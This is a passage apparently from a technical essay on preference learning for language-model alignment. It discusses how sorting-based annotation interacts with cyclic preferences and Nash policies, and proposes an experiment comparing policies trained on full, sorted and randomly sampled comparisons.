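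Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is less sensitive than a reward model to which responses people happened to compare. With unlimited data, this is true for the pairs people compared, but a preference model doesn't help with the pairs that sorting skips.

Sorting the same items several times can recover a cycle. If an annotator always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the items arrive in random order each time, the lists A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are equally common. In the pooled labels, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two thirds of the time each, and the Nash policy again chooses each item a third of the time. So it is worth shuffling the items whenever a project sorts them more than once. But each preference in the cycle has fallen from 100% to 67%, and one list each from Ann, Ben and Chloe, whose preferences are all transitive, would produce the same labels.

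Researchers could test directly how sorting affects the trained policy by reusing the complete sets of comparisons needed to test cyclic preference models. They could replay a sort on the recorded judgements, keep only the comparisons it would have requested, and infer the rest from the sorted order. They could then train one Nash policy on the full data, one on the sorted version and one on a random sample of the same number of comparisons. Finally, the same annotators could judge which policy's answers they prefer, especially on prompts where they had repeated a cycle.
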